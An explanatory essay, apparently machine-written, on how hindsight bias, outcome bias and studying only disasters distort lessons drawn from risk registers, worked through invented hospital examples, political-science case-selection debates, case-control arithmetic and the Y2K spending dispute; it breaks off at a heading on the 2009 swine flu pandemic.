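# Hindsight bias and case selection in lessons from risk registers that missed disasters

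## Risk registers, missed disasters and the two biases

A risk register is an organisation's dated list of the risks it has identified, usually with a likelihood, an impact, an owner and a treatment for each. Banks, hospitals, government departments and engineering firms keep registers, and auditors read them to judge whether the people in charge know what could go wrong. After a disaster, investigators check the register and often find that the danger was missing. The obvious lesson seems to be that the organisation should have listed the risk and that auditors elsewhere should look for the same gap.

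Two problems weaken that lesson. Investigators know what happened, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. They also study almost only disasters, so they rarely examine organisations that left the same risk off their registers and came to no harm.

### What a register contains

The International Organization for Standardization defines a risk register as a record of information about identified risks. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a template with twelve fields. The template is for cybersecurity, but its main fields match those that the US budget office describes as typical of any register. The entry below, for an invented hospital, loosely follows this template.

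| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | 14, reviewed 3 March 2025 |
| Priority | High |
| Description | If the river floods the basement during a power cut, the water could disable both backup generators and leave intensive care without electricity |
| Category | Buildings and utilities |
| Likelihood | 2% a year |
| Impact | £6 million, and danger to patients' lives |
| Exposure | £120,000 a year |
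| Response | Mitigate: move the generators to the first floor, at a cost of £400,000 |
| Owner | Director of estates |
| Status | Open; the board decides on funding in June |

Exposure is the loss multiplied by its probability, here £6 million times 0.02. The figure excludes the danger to life, and many organisations use words such as "low" and "high" for harms that are hard to price.

The description gives a whole scenario, with a cause, a weakness and a consequence. Quinn and colleagues warn against entries that amount to "I'm worried about floods", because nobody can analyse them. Vague entries also make it hard to judge later whether a register missed a risk. If the hospital had written only "flooding" and the generators had then failed under water, reviewers would have to decide after the event how strictly to read the entry, and that choice would determine whether they counted the risk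 as listed or omitted.

### How a risk gets onto the register

Many people contribute to a risk register. In the scheme that Quinn and colleagues describe, each important system has its own register, and risk officers merge these into registers for the organisation and then for the whole enterprise. Senior leaders decide how much risk to accept, and every entry has an owner who is accountable for it.

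To find risks, staff list the assets that the organisation depends on, the threats to those assets, the weaknesses that a threat could exploit and the consequences if it did. They ask both what could stop a critical function and what each known threat could damage. Quinn and colleagues tell them to consider past events at similar organisations, and caution against overconfidence, groupthink, following trends and dwelling on whatever threat comes most readily to mind.

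Some of the risks this search finds are left out of the register. Leaders may set a minimum exposure for inclusion, and Quinn and colleagues accept that many risks are so low that a register need not include them. For example, if the chance of an airliner crashing into the invented hospital is one in ten million a year and the loss would be £500 million, the exposure is £50 a year, and there are too many risks of that size to list. The top-level document, the risk profile, leaves out more, since it is a ranked list of the most significant risks and is not meant to be complete. Staff also archive risks that no longer seem relevant.

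A risk can be missing from the register an investigator reads because nobody thought of it, because somebody judged it too small to list, because it was in a departmental register and disappeared when the registers were merged, or because staff archived it two years earlier. The finding that "it was not on the register" covers all of these cases, which call for quite different remedies.

### What an auditor checks

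Internal auditors do not normally write the risk register. The Chartered IIA says in *Risk assessments and prioritisation of internal audit work* that the audit function should be able to form an independent view of whether the organisation has identified its key risks, including emerging and systemic ones, and how well it manages them. CIPFA, the British accountancy body for public services, requires auditors at least to review the organisation's processes for identifying, analysing and managing risks. In *Assessing the Risk Management Process*, the IIA suggests starting with a maturity model, a graded scale for rating how the organisation handles risk.

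Checking a register for completeness is harder than checking a cash balance, because there is no master list to compare it with. An auditor can test the process by asking whether people who run the critical systems took part, whether every department applied the same threshold for leaving a risk out, whether serious entries in the lower registers reappear higher up, and whether anyone revisits the archive. Alternatively, the auditor can bring a list of candidate risks and see which ones are missing. Disasters at similar organisations are the obvious source for that list, so whatever distorts the lessons of those disasters also distorts the audit.

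### Four possible results

Over any given period a risk is either on the register or off it, and the event either happens or does not.

| | The event occurred | The event did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed** | The organisation had named the danger, but its treatment failed, came too late or only limited the harm | The treatment worked, or the organisation was lucky, or the entry was a false alarm |
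| **Omitted** | A miss | A correct omission, or a lucky one |

A miss is a harmful event that occurred and was not on the register beforehand. Calling an event a miss does not imply that the omission was a mistake. If an airliner hit the hospital, that would be a miss even though it had been sensible to leave the risk off. A correct omission is a risk left off the register that did not occur and was too improbable or too small to justify listing. Both conditions matter, because an organisation can also ignore a serious danger for years without it occurring. A false alarm is a listed risk that did not occur and did not justify the attention it received. The risk to the hospital's generators would not be a false alarm if the river stayed low, because a 2% annual chance of losing power to intensive care deserved attention regardless of the outcome.

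Inquiries normally cover the left-hand column, the risks that materialised. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, remark that we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. A thorough inquiry may also cover the rest of the register, including some listed risks that never occurred, but only at the organisation that had the disaster. The bottom right-hand cell is the hardest to observe, because an omitted risk that never materialised leaves neither an entry nor an event to investigate. Reported near misses, events that could have become disasters but did not, give a partial view of the right-hand column.

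### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to overrate how likely, inevitable or foreseeable it was beforehand. Roese and Vohs (2012) divide it into three components in *Hindsight Bias*.

The first is distorted memory of one's own earlier estimate. A risk manager who put the chance of a flooded basement at 2% in March remembers, after it floods in December, having said something closer to 10%. A dated register is a good way to correct this. But if the committee left the risk off the register, there may be no figure to check anyone's memory against.

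Felt inevitability is the belief that, given the circumstances, the event had to happen. Felt foreseeability is the belief that one could have seen it coming, or did. Blank and Nestler argue in *Perceiving events as both inevitable and unforeseeable in hindsight* that an event can seem both inevitable and unforeseeable. For example, a pipe that had corroded for years inside a sealed wall was bound to burst, but an inspector walking past could not have known. An inquiry that traces an unbroken chain of causes up to the disaster therefore does not show that anybody could have written the entry missing from the risk register.

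Psychologists disagree somewhat about how the components of hindsight bias relate. Blank, Nestler and colleagues, in *How many hindsight biases are there?*, treat them as separable and partly independent. Roese and Vohs arrange them in a hierarchy, with memory at the bottom and foreseeability at the top, so that people who believe an event was foreseeable also tend to believe it was inevitable. They concede that the evidence for this hierarchy is sparse. Foreseeability matters most to an auditor, because "they should have listed it" is a claim about what people could have known.

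Roese and Vohs trace hindsight bias partly to the way people make sense of events. People who learn an outcome recall the facts that fit it and join them into a story. They then mistake the ease of following that story for evidence that the outcome was likely all along. A wish to see the world as orderly also contributes to the bias.

It is still reasonable to learn from a disaster. Roese and Vohs describe a malpractice suit in which a doctor who has seen an unmistakable tumour on a recent X-ray testifies that a colleague should have spotted it on an earlier one, which looks normal to the unaided eye. The later X-ray is a proper guide to treating the patient now, but a poor guide to what the first doctor could have seen. Similarly, a hospital whose generators have just flooded should put flooding on its next register, but anyone judging whether last year's register was deficient should use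 only the information available last year.

### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision, made on the same information, as worse when it turned out badly. It can occur with hindsight bias, but it does not depend on any mistake about probability.

Baron and Hershey describe a case that shows the difference between the two biases. A 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes him pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate, and the man dies. Suppose a reviewer, asked what the risk was before the operation, correctly answers 8%. Hindsight bias has not affected her estimate, but she still rates the physician's decision lower than she would have if the man had lived. Experiments have found both biases,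 and a reviewer who guards carefully against hindsight bias can still judge a decision by its outcome.

Outcomes can still be relevant to judging a decision. Baron and Hershey distinguish what only the decision maker knew, what only the later judge knows, and what both know. If the judge cannot see what the decision maker knew, a bad outcome is reasonable evidence about it. Someone who knows nothing about a space-shuttle accident except that it happened may reasonably start by supposing that somebody decided badly. That supposition should count for less as the judge learns more about how the decision was made. Where the minutes record what a risk committee knew and why it left a danger off the register, the disaster adds little to an assessment of the committee's reasoning.

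An outcome can also be evidence about the odds of the next one when those odds are uncertain. Someone who doesn't know how many red cards a deck holds learns a little from each draw, but would learn nothing if they knew the deck was an ordinary one and returned each card after drawing it. A hospital unsure of its flood risk should raise its estimate after a flood, and it can do so without criticizing the people who made the earlier estimate.

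### Selecting on the outcome

The remaining problem is selecting on the outcome, which means choosing cases because the result of interest, here a disaster, occurred in them. This makes the sample faulty, even if the person studying the cases makes no error of judgement.

A reader free of both biases could work through twenty inquiry reports, accurately reconstruct what each organisation knew, and judge each decision without regard to its result. Even if the danger was missing from the register in most of the twenty cases, she could not conclude that a missing entry is a warning sign. She would not know how many organisations without a disaster had the same gap, and perhaps most of them did.

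To find out, she needs a comparison group of similar organisations that had no disaster, examined in the same way as those that did. She could then estimate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common a feature is among organisations that had a disaster as among those that did not. Hiding the outcome from a reviewer, where possible, guards against hindsight bias and outcome bias, but it does not correct the imbalance in the sample.

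Auditors of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face this difficulty in practice. They also audit the developers' frontier safety frameworks, the published documents in which each developer states which severe risks it tracks and what it will do at set levels of capability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most AI-specific risk standards predate frontier models and that rapid technical change has left little stable scientific consensus. Researchers have therefore adapted methods from nuclear power and aviation and compared AI practice with healthcare standards. Auditors who want cases of missed disasters likewise look to older industries because those industries have longer records.

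## What a sample made up only of disasters can show

Political scientists who study revolutions, wars and economic miracles usually choose countries that had one. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, points out that this can show what the chosen countries have in common, but not whether the others lack it.

Invented numbers make it easier to see how much the other half matters for risk registers.

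### Three populations behind one finding

Suppose 1,000 organisations face the same kind of risk, and 10 of them have the disaster. Investigators read those 10 organisations' risk registers and find that 8 omitted the risk. Nobody reads the other 990 registers, so any row of this table could describe them.

| Organisations without a disaster that omitted the risk | Disaster rate among all that omitted it | Disaster rate among all that listed it | Likelihood ratio for omission |
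|---|---|---|---|
| 792 of 990 (80%) | 8 of 800, or 1.00% | 2 of 200, or 1.00% | 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1 |
| 396 of 990 (40%) | 8 of 404, or 1.98% | 2 of 596, or 0.34% | 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 |
| 891 of 990 (90%) | 8 of 899, or 0.89% | 2 of 101, or 1.98% | 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 0.89 |

In every row, eight of the ten organisations that had disasters omitted the risk. If 792 of the others also omitted it, a missing entry doesn't help an auditor predict disaster. If only 396 did, the organisations that omitted the risk had disasters almost six times as often as those that listed it. If 891 did, the organisations that omitted it had disasters less than half as often, and an auditor who treated a missing entry as a warning sign would focus on the safer group.

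The likelihood ratio determines how much an auditor should change her estimate of the odds of a disaster after reading a register. Before she reads one, the odds are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. If the register omits the risk, she multiplies those odds by the ratio. A ratio of 2 raises them to only 2 to 99, a probability of 1.98%, so about 98 of every 100 organisations that left the risk off had no disaster.

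### Why listing a risk can go with more disasters

Organisations that listed a risk most likely suffer from it more often because they are more exposed to it. A hospital on a flood plain has good reason to put flooding on its register, while a hospital on a hill may sensibly leave it off. Suppose that 891 of the organisations without a disaster omitted the risk, and that 200 of the 1,000 stand on flood plains.

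| | Listed the risk | Omitted the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flood plain | 2 disasters among 100 (2%) | 4 disasters among 100 (4%) |
| Higher ground | 0 disasters among 1 | 4 disasters among 799 (0.5%) |
| Everyone | 2 disasters among 101 (1.98%) | 8 disasters among 899 (0.89%) |

On the flood plains, organisations that listed the risk had half the disaster rate of those that omitted it. In the whole population, organisations that listed the risk had more than twice the rate of those that omitted it, because nearly all of them were on flood plains. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a third factor, here exposure, affects both whether an organisation lists the risk and its chance of disaster.

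Confounding can also make leaving a risk off the register look more harmful than it is. Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, gives the example of weak states, which may be more likely both to attract foreign attack and to have revolutions. A link between attack and revolution therefore need not mean that one causes the other. Similarly, careless managers might neglect both the register and the generators. Organisations with missing entries would then have more disasters, but adding the entries would not by itself protect anyone.

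### What changed when Geddes added the missing cases

Geddes re-tested several well-known arguments on wider sets of cases, including one about labour repression. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid growth in poor countries had mostly studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled workers and unions, and many of these scholars concluded that such control helped growth.

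Geddes took Taiwan and the developing countries for which the World Bank had data, leaving out Communist states, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those with long civil wars. She scored each from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with growth per head between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and the fitted line sloped slightly downwards. Slow-growing countries repressed labour about as often as fast-growing ones. Geddes doesn't claim to have disproved the theory, since a test that controlled for other causes might still find an effect. But the pattern that had persuaded people disappeared once she included the slow-growing countries.

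She found a less obvious version of the problem among specialists on East Asia. Within that region, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth, and the sample included slower growers such as the Philippines. But East Asian economies grew unusually fast on average, so choosing the region came close to choosing cases by their outcome. An auditor who read every register in one accident-prone industry, whether or not a disaster followed, could make the same mistake by applying the result to other industries.

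Another re-test concerned Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions*, which argued from France, Russia and China that foreign military pressure helps cause revolutions. Skocpol had used contrasting cases for other steps of her argument, but not for this one. Geddes tested the claim on Latin American countries with the class and village structures that Skocpol's theory requires. To avoid arguments about what counted as a threat, she counted only cases in which a country had lost a war and been invaded or lost territory. She found seven such defeats with no revolution in the following twenty years. Bolivia fitted the theory, with a defeat in 1935 and a revolution in 1952. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat.

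Geddes concluded that Skocpol would have reached a different view from a broader range of cases. Sekhon accepts her criticism of the research design but draws the opposite conclusion from her numbers. One defeat in eight was followed by a revolution. For periods without a defeat, Sekhon divides the countries' histories into twenty-year blocks and finds a rate between 1 in 18 and 1 in 34, depending on which countries he includes. Revolutions were therefore rare after defeats and rarer without them, as one would expect if foreign threats make revolution more likely but not certain. The rate after defeats rests on a single revolution, which is weak evidence, and Sekhon says it is unclear how to test whether the difference could be due to chance.

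A manager would make the same mistake by defending a missing register entry with examples of dozens of organisations that left the same risk off and came to no harm. In the invented population, organisations that omitted the risk had six times the disaster rate of those that listed it, even though 396 of the omissions were harmless. Counting harmless omissions only helps if somebody also counts the organisations that listed the risk.

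Geddes also examined how the choice of end date can affect a conclusion. The economist Albert Hirschman had argued from Chile's history that inflation would be controlled as competing groups learned that their struggle was futile. His figures stopped in 1961, after two years of low inflation. Geddes extended them to 1972 and found no sign of such learning. An inquiry report's history of a risk register also stops at an unusual moment, the day of the disaster. If the risk committee missed two meetings in the final six months, a reader may see a decline that led to the disaster, even if the committee had been missing meetings just as often for years.

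Geddes accepts that a sample chosen by its outcome can explain differences among the cases in it. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, show that even this is risky. In their illustration, each extra point on a supposed cause goes with 0.77 of a point on the outcome, but only 0.18 when they keep just the cases with high outcomes. The figure falls because a case with a low score on the supposed cause can reach the high group only if something else raised its outcome, so other influences look more important within that group than they are. Selecting on the outcome can therefore hide a real warning sign as well as create a false one. An investigator who compares severe disasters with milder ones, to see whether worse registers go with worse damage, may find too weak a link.

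### Learning only from survivors

Business writers tend to make the opposite choice and study successful companies. In an article for Stanford's business school, Krakovsky (2004) reports that Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, jokes to his students that all successful executives brush their teeth. Krakovsky also describes a seminar where a speaker said that people who had founded several companies were unusually persistent and good at winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought that someone would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

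Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argues that samples of survivors make risky practices look better than they are. Risky strategies tend to end very well or very badly, and the companies that fail often drop out of the sample. Observers then see a link between risk and success that may not exist among all companies.

Studying only failures has the same problem as studying only successes. Suppose that of 100 bold companies, 20 do very well, 20 fail and 60 do moderately well, while of 100 cautious companies, 5 do very well, 5 fail and 90 do moderately well. Bold companies make up 80% of the big successes and 80% of the failures, so someone who studies only the big successes will recommend boldness, and someone who studies only the failures will warn against it. Someone who studies both groups but no other companies will find the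 same share of bold companies in each and may conclude that boldness makes no difference. In fact, boldness quadruples the chance of each extreme, from 5% to 20%, but nobody can see this without data on the 150 companies that did moderately well.

According to Denrell, missing data are only part of the difficulty. Even people who know as much about failed companies as about successful ones tend to call the same conduct visionary when a company succeeds and reckless when it fails. This is a form of outcome bias, and adding cases doesn't remove it.

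Organisations with the longest clean records may be a poor comparison group for an auditor, because those records can come from lasting luck. In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 companies whose performance was the sum of skill and luck, and in each period they replaced the worst-performing tenth with newcomers. When luck lasted for a company's whole life and could be extreme, the share of skilled companies rose at first and then fell back to about half, where it had started. Only companies with enormous luck survived that long, and both skilled and unskilled companies could have it. When luck was drawn afresh in every period, the share of skilled companies kept rising. A hospital on a hill has the lasting kind of luck, so fifty years without a flood are little evidence of how good its risk committee is.

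### What disasters alone can establish

One disaster is enough to prove that a system can fail in a particular way. If a flooded basement has cut off power to one intensive care unit, a hospital with the same layout has reason to check its own generators without waiting for a study of 1,000 hospitals. But one disaster doesn't show how likely the failure is or whether moving the generators is worth the money.

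Disasters can also refute the claim that a disaster happens only to organisations that left the risk off their registers, or equivalently, that listing a risk guarantees safety from it. One failed organisation that had listed the risk is enough, and two of the ten invented organisations had. But no number of disasters can refute the claim that omitting a risk always leads to disaster, because the counterexamples are organisations that omitted the risk and had no disaster.

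Disasters can also suggest hypotheses. Geddes values studies of selected cases because they show in detail how events come about and help identify plausible causes, but she argues that they cannot test the theories drawn from them.

Dion (1998), in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study*, thinks this goes too far. He argues that a researcher testing whether revolutions happen only when a state is in crisis should collect revolutions and check each one for a crisis. Crises that did not lead to revolution are irrelevant, because a necessary condition does not guarantee the outcome. For such a test, selecting on the outcome is the correct procedure. Dion adds that some of the scholars Geddes criticised were making claims about necessary conditions. Frederic Deyo, for example, had called a compliant workforce a prerequisite of East Asian growth.

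Such a test may need only a few cases. Dion starts with two hypotheses he considers equally likely, that either every revolution follows a state crisis or only half of them do. A given revolution is twice as likely to have followed a crisis if the first hypothesis is true, so finding one that did raises the probability of that hypothesis from 50% to 67%. Five in a row raise it above 95%. If the second hypothesis is instead that 90% of revolutions follow a crisis, the researcher needs nearly 30 cases to reach the same level.

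If all ten failed organisations had omitted the risk, instead of eight, the natural alternative to "omission is necessary" would be that failed organisations omit the risk about as often as everyone else. If half of all organisations omit it, ten out of ten is strong evidence against that alternative. If 90% omit it, ten out of ten would occur by chance about 35% of the time, and someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should end up only 74% confident that omission is necessary. Dion's method does not require cases without a disaster, but choosing a sensible alternative is hard without knowing how common omission is among organisations in general.

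Another limit does not depend on the choice of alternative. Let *p* be the share of all such disasters in which the register had listed the risk. If ten disasters are drawn at random, the chance that the register omitted the risk in all ten is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.26. Ten omissions out of ten are therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with up to about 26% of such disasters happening to organisations that had listed the risk.

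Even the 26% figure assumes a random sample, and collections of disasters are seldom random. Dion warns against letting the supposed cause influence the choice of cases. He notes that Skocpol came to the French case while studying European political development, a field whose literature already emphasised state crises. A casebook of risk-management failures has the same selection problem if its editor chose disasters partly because the register had omitted something.

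Necessary conditions of any kind can have two further problems. First, they can be trivial. Oxygen is necessary for a presidential election, but it doesn't help anyone forecast one. Similarly, if almost every organisation omits a risk, the omission could be necessary for the disaster and still be useless to an auditor. Second, they may depend on loose definitions. Dion points out that a researcher who defines "domestic crisis" loosely enough will find one before any event. In the same way, an investigator who describes a flood in enough detail, including which door the water came through, can conclude that no register ever listed it.

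### Adding a sample of organisations that did not fail

Reading 990 more registers would be a lot of work. Epidemiologists use a less laborious method to study rare diseases, called a case-control study. They compare how common a suspected cause is among people who have the disease (the cases) and among a sample of people who do not (the controls).

In the invented population, this means reading the registers of all 10 failed organisations and of 50 chosen at random from the other 990. If 40% of the 990 omitted the risk, about 20 of the 50 will have omitted it. The odds of omission are then 8 to 2, or 4, among the failures and 20 to 30, or two-thirds, among the controls. Dividing 4 by two-thirds gives an odds ratio of 6. Reading all 1,000 registers would give the same ratio, because random sampling reduces the numbers that omitted and listed the risk by about the same proportion, and 396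 to 594 is also two-thirds. If 80% of the 990 had omitted the risk, the odds ratio would have been 1, and if 90% had, it would have been 0.44.

The odds ratio of 6 is close to the ratio of the two disaster rates, 5.9. *Authors' Reply* (Rosendaal and Reitsma, 2006) explains that the two figures differ only by a factor equal to the ratio of the chances of escaping harm, and both chances are nearly 1 when harm is rare. Political scientists use the method to study wars. The lecture notes *Rare Events*, citing work by King and Zeng, describe gathering data on the years in which pairs of countries fought and on a smaller random selection of years in which they did not.

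*Tutorials in population neuroimaging*, a guide to epidemiology for brain researchers, stresses that controls need to be examined in the same way as cases, which is difficult with risk registers. An inquiry may spend a year in a failed hospital's archives, reading departmental registers and old drafts. If a researcher then asks fifty other hospitals for only their top-level registers, she will count some risks as omitted when they were listed in lower-level registers. The controls will look worse than they are, and the study may miss a real warning sign.

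The researcher should also read each control's register as it stood before the disaster, because hospitals that read about a flooded basement may add flooding to their own registers the following month. *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies* makes a related point about medical research, where the odds ratio can be slightly off if the suspected cause becomes more or less common during a study and researchers don't control for time.

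A case-control study is as vulnerable to confounding as any other comparison. In the flood-plain example, drawing controls from everywhere would give an odds ratio of 0.44 and make omission look protective. Comparing only organisations on flood plains would give a ratio of about 2. The researcher can make that correction only if she knows that exposure matters and can measure it.

Ten disasters are also too few to estimate the odds ratio precisely. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around the odds ratio of 6 runs from about 1.2 to 31. Reading all 990 of the other registers would narrow it only to between 1.3 and 28. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the ten disasters, mainly because only two of their registers had listed the risk.

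A case-control study cannot give the disaster rates themselves. In the sample of 60, 8 of the 28 organisations that omitted the risk had a disaster, or 29%, but that figure depends on the researcher's decision to read 50 controls. With 500 controls, it would have been about 4%. To calculate the true rates, she needs the base rate, which is the share of all organisations that had a disaster.

Estimating only the ratio of the rates takes less data. *Method to estimate relative risk using exposed proportion and case group data* estimates it from the cases and the share of the whole population with the suspected cause. For registers, if *E* is the share of all organisations that omitted the risk, the ratio is (8 ÷ 2) × (1 − *E*) ÷ *E*. When 404 of the 1,000 omitted it, the ratio is 5.9. A survey of ordinary registers could supply *E*, even if it did not record which organisations later failed.

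How much an auditor should care about an omission still depends on the base rate of disasters. With 10 disasters among 1,000 organisations, an odds ratio of 6 means about 16 more disasters per 1,000 organisations among those that omitted the risk than among those that listed it. If the same 10 disasters had occurred among 100,000 organisations, and 40% of the others had still omitted the risk, the odds ratio would still be 6, but the difference would be about 17 per 100,000.

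## Why risks rightly left off a register leave no trace

Harmless omissions are hard to find in a risk register because the usual template has room only for the risks that somebody decided to list, not for those the committee considered and rejected. A log of rejected risks would fill the gap, but organisations seldom keep one. In practice, people look up an omitted risk only if it happens.

### The misses of a perfect ranking

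Suppose an organisation faces 5,000 possible, equally harmful scenarios, and its risk committee knows the probability of each. The committee lists the 50 most likely.

| | Number of scenarios | Chance of each per year | Expected events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 50 | 2% | 1.00 |
| Omitted | 4,950 | 0.02% | 0.99 |

Nobody could rank the scenarios better, and each listed scenario is a hundred times as likely as each omitted one. Even so, about half of all events will be misses, because omitted scenarios outnumber listed ones 99 to 1. The organisation should expect about ten misses in a decade and, if the scenarios are independent, has a 63% chance of at least one in any given year.

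Suppose one of the omitted scenarios occurs and a crane collapses across the only access road. An inquiry finds that the register did not mention cranes and recommends an entry. Unless the collapse shows that the original estimate was wrong, the new entry will cover an event expected once every 5,000 years. The committee would have to add 2,475 entries to halve the number of misses.

A miss is therefore weak evidence against the committee. A committee that chose its 50 scenarios at random would have about two misses a year instead of one, and its chance of at least one miss in a year would be about 86%. A reviewer who learns only that there was a miss last year should multiply the odds that the committee chose at random by less than 1.4. The events that were on the register are much more informative. Any given event is about 50 times as likely to have been on the first committee's register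 as on the random one, but people investigating a miss have little reason to look for listed events.

The number of misses also depends on how finely the committee divides its scenarios. If 500 of the rare scenarios would all block the access road, a single entry for losing the road has a probability of nearly 10% a year and belongs at the top of the register. The committee would then deserve criticism for omitting the loss of the road, but not for omitting the crane.

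### When an improbable risk belongs on the register

Ranking risks correctly doesn't settle where the list should stop. Listing a risk is worthwhile when

probability × loss × share of the loss averted > cost,

with the probability and the cost both measured per year. The share averted is the part of the loss that the entry, and whatever people do because of it, would prevent. The cost includes staff time and the treatment itself.

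Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year and would cause a loss of $10 billion. If listing the risk would avert 10% of that loss, the expected saving is 0.0001 × $10 billion × 0.1, or $100,000 a year. A committee that could achieve this for $30,000 a year should list the risk, even though the disaster has a 99.8% chance of not occurring in the next 20 years. Low probability alone therefore doesn't justify leaving a risk off the register. A committee that wrongly omits such a risk will almost certainly never find out, so wrong omissions can leave as little trace as correct ones.

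By the same test, the committee with the perfect ranking can be good or bad, depending on how much each event costs. Suppose that each entry costs $1,000 a year and reduces the loss from its scenario by 10%. If every event costs $1 million, an entry for one of the rare scenarios is worth $20 a year, and the committee is right to omit it. If every event costs $1 billion, the same entry is worth $20,000 a year, and the committee should have listed all 5,000 scenarios. The ranking and the expected number of misses are identical in the two cases, but a reviewer can tell them apart by doing this arithmetic, without knowing which scenario occurred.

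Uncertainty about the probability can strengthen the case for listing a risk. If a committee thinks the chance of the $10 billion loss is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, the average is about 1 in 2,000, which makes the entry worth $505,000 a year. That probability is about five times the 1 in 10,000 that can look like a sensible compromise.

A precaution that covers many risks can also be worthwhile when none of them merits its own entry. With losses of $1 million per event, the 4,950 omitted scenarios together cost the organisation an expected $990,000 a year. A trained response team that averted 10% of that would be worth $99,000 a year, without anyone having to predict which scenario would occur. Under this test, listing a risk that nobody can do anything about has no value, however large the loss.

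### Why a successful precaution looks like a false alarm

If a hospital moves its generators upstairs and the river then floods the basement, everyone can see the benefit of the move. But when it replaces an ageing pipe and no pipe bursts, nobody can tell whether the old one would have lasted. The hospital's accounts show the cost of the new pipe but not the flood it may have prevented.

Suppose a hospital replaces a pipe that had a 2% chance of bursting each year with one that cannot burst. The next ten years are certain to pass without a burst. This would be equally true if the old pipe had been sound, so those ten years do not show whether the hospital needed a new one. Even if the hospital had kept the old pipe, it would have had an 82% chance of ten years without a burst.

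Better evidence has to come from examining the old pipe or from following similar pipes that nobody replaced. Reviewers of the year 2000 computer problem and of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had some evidence of both kinds, but they still disagreed.

### The year 2000 problem

Programmers had long saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s many officials expected this bug, known as Y2K, to cause failures in systems from payrolls to lifts. American government and business spent about $100 billion preparing, and one journalist put the worldwide figure at $500 billion. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the known faults in the United States were minor and short-lived. They included late Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies and trouble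 with emergency telephone lines in several places.

The committee judged that the spending had been necessary, because evidence from 1998 and early 1999 had made the consequences of inaction look too dire to justify a smaller effort. That is the right kind of reason, since it depends on what people knew beforehand. But the senators had spent almost two years urging organisations to do this work, so they were also judging their own advice.

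The economist John Quiggin reached the opposite conclusion in *The Y2K scare* (2005). He accepts that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems, but argues that most of the money was wasted. His main evidence is that hardly any of the countries and organisations that did little to prepare had significant trouble. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated late that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern European and poorer countries almost entirely ignored the problem, as did many small businesses and schools.

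The countries that did little may have been less exposed, like the hospitals on hills. The Senate committee noted that American systems were more interconnected than most. It added that late starters had borrowed tools and lessons from countries that began early, that some organisations had set their clocks back, and that others had kept extra staff ready to run systems by hand.

Quiggin finds it absurd to suggest that Italy had too few computers to be at risk. He adds that less advanced countries relied more on old software, where the bug should have been worst. He also asks why Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, did not copy other people's solutions if late starters could do so cheaply. But there would have been less to copy if every country had waited.

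Records of what went wrong abroad are also incomplete. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Germany and Britain, had reported no incidents to the international centre that collected such reports, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of those countries. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that many people overseas had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems, as Deseret News reported in *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. The unreported problems could include billing errors, but a national power cut would have been hard to hide, so under-reporting doesn't support the more alarming predictions.

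Engineers also examined the hazard directly. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, to fail. After tests in late 1999, analysts predicted a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. This is good evidence that people had overestimated that part of the danger, and it doesn't depend on how little went wrong afterwards. But it came after organisations had been spending money for several years.

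Quiggin argues that sceptics had enough evidence by the middle of 1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur that year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero. Zero is a reasonable best estimate but not a safe upper limit. If failures are independent, seeing none in a year is compatible at the 95% level with an expected number of up to three that year, and so with an expected five or six in 2000.

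Some people were sceptical about Y2K before the outcome was known. Quiggin published his doubts in September 1999. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* describes an Australian Treasury assessment that the greatest immediate threat was lost business and consumer confidence. But other people had predicted the collapse of society, so somebody would have been right whatever happened. Picking out the successful forecasters afterwards is another way of selecting on the outcome.

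Critics and defenders of the Y2K repairs agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Quiggin, a critic, wanted vigorous repairs to critical systems that had to run continuously, and recommended fixing faults in everything else as they appeared. In reply to his later essay, a software engineer recalled finding faults that would have affected a laboratory service with millions of patients. The evidence best supports the narrower criticism that Y2K belonged on the register but organisations repaired too many systems in advance.

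Managers had little incentive to be more selective about Y2K repairs. As Quiggin explains, someone who argued for waiting had little to gain if things went well and risked blame or a lawsuit if they didn't. Someone who repaired everything could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong at New Year. Australia's 17-page official account of its programme contained no analysis of costs and benefits. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin's *Y2K* found that hardly anybody had changed their mind and that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on whether the work had been worthwhile.

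### The 2009 swine flu pandemic

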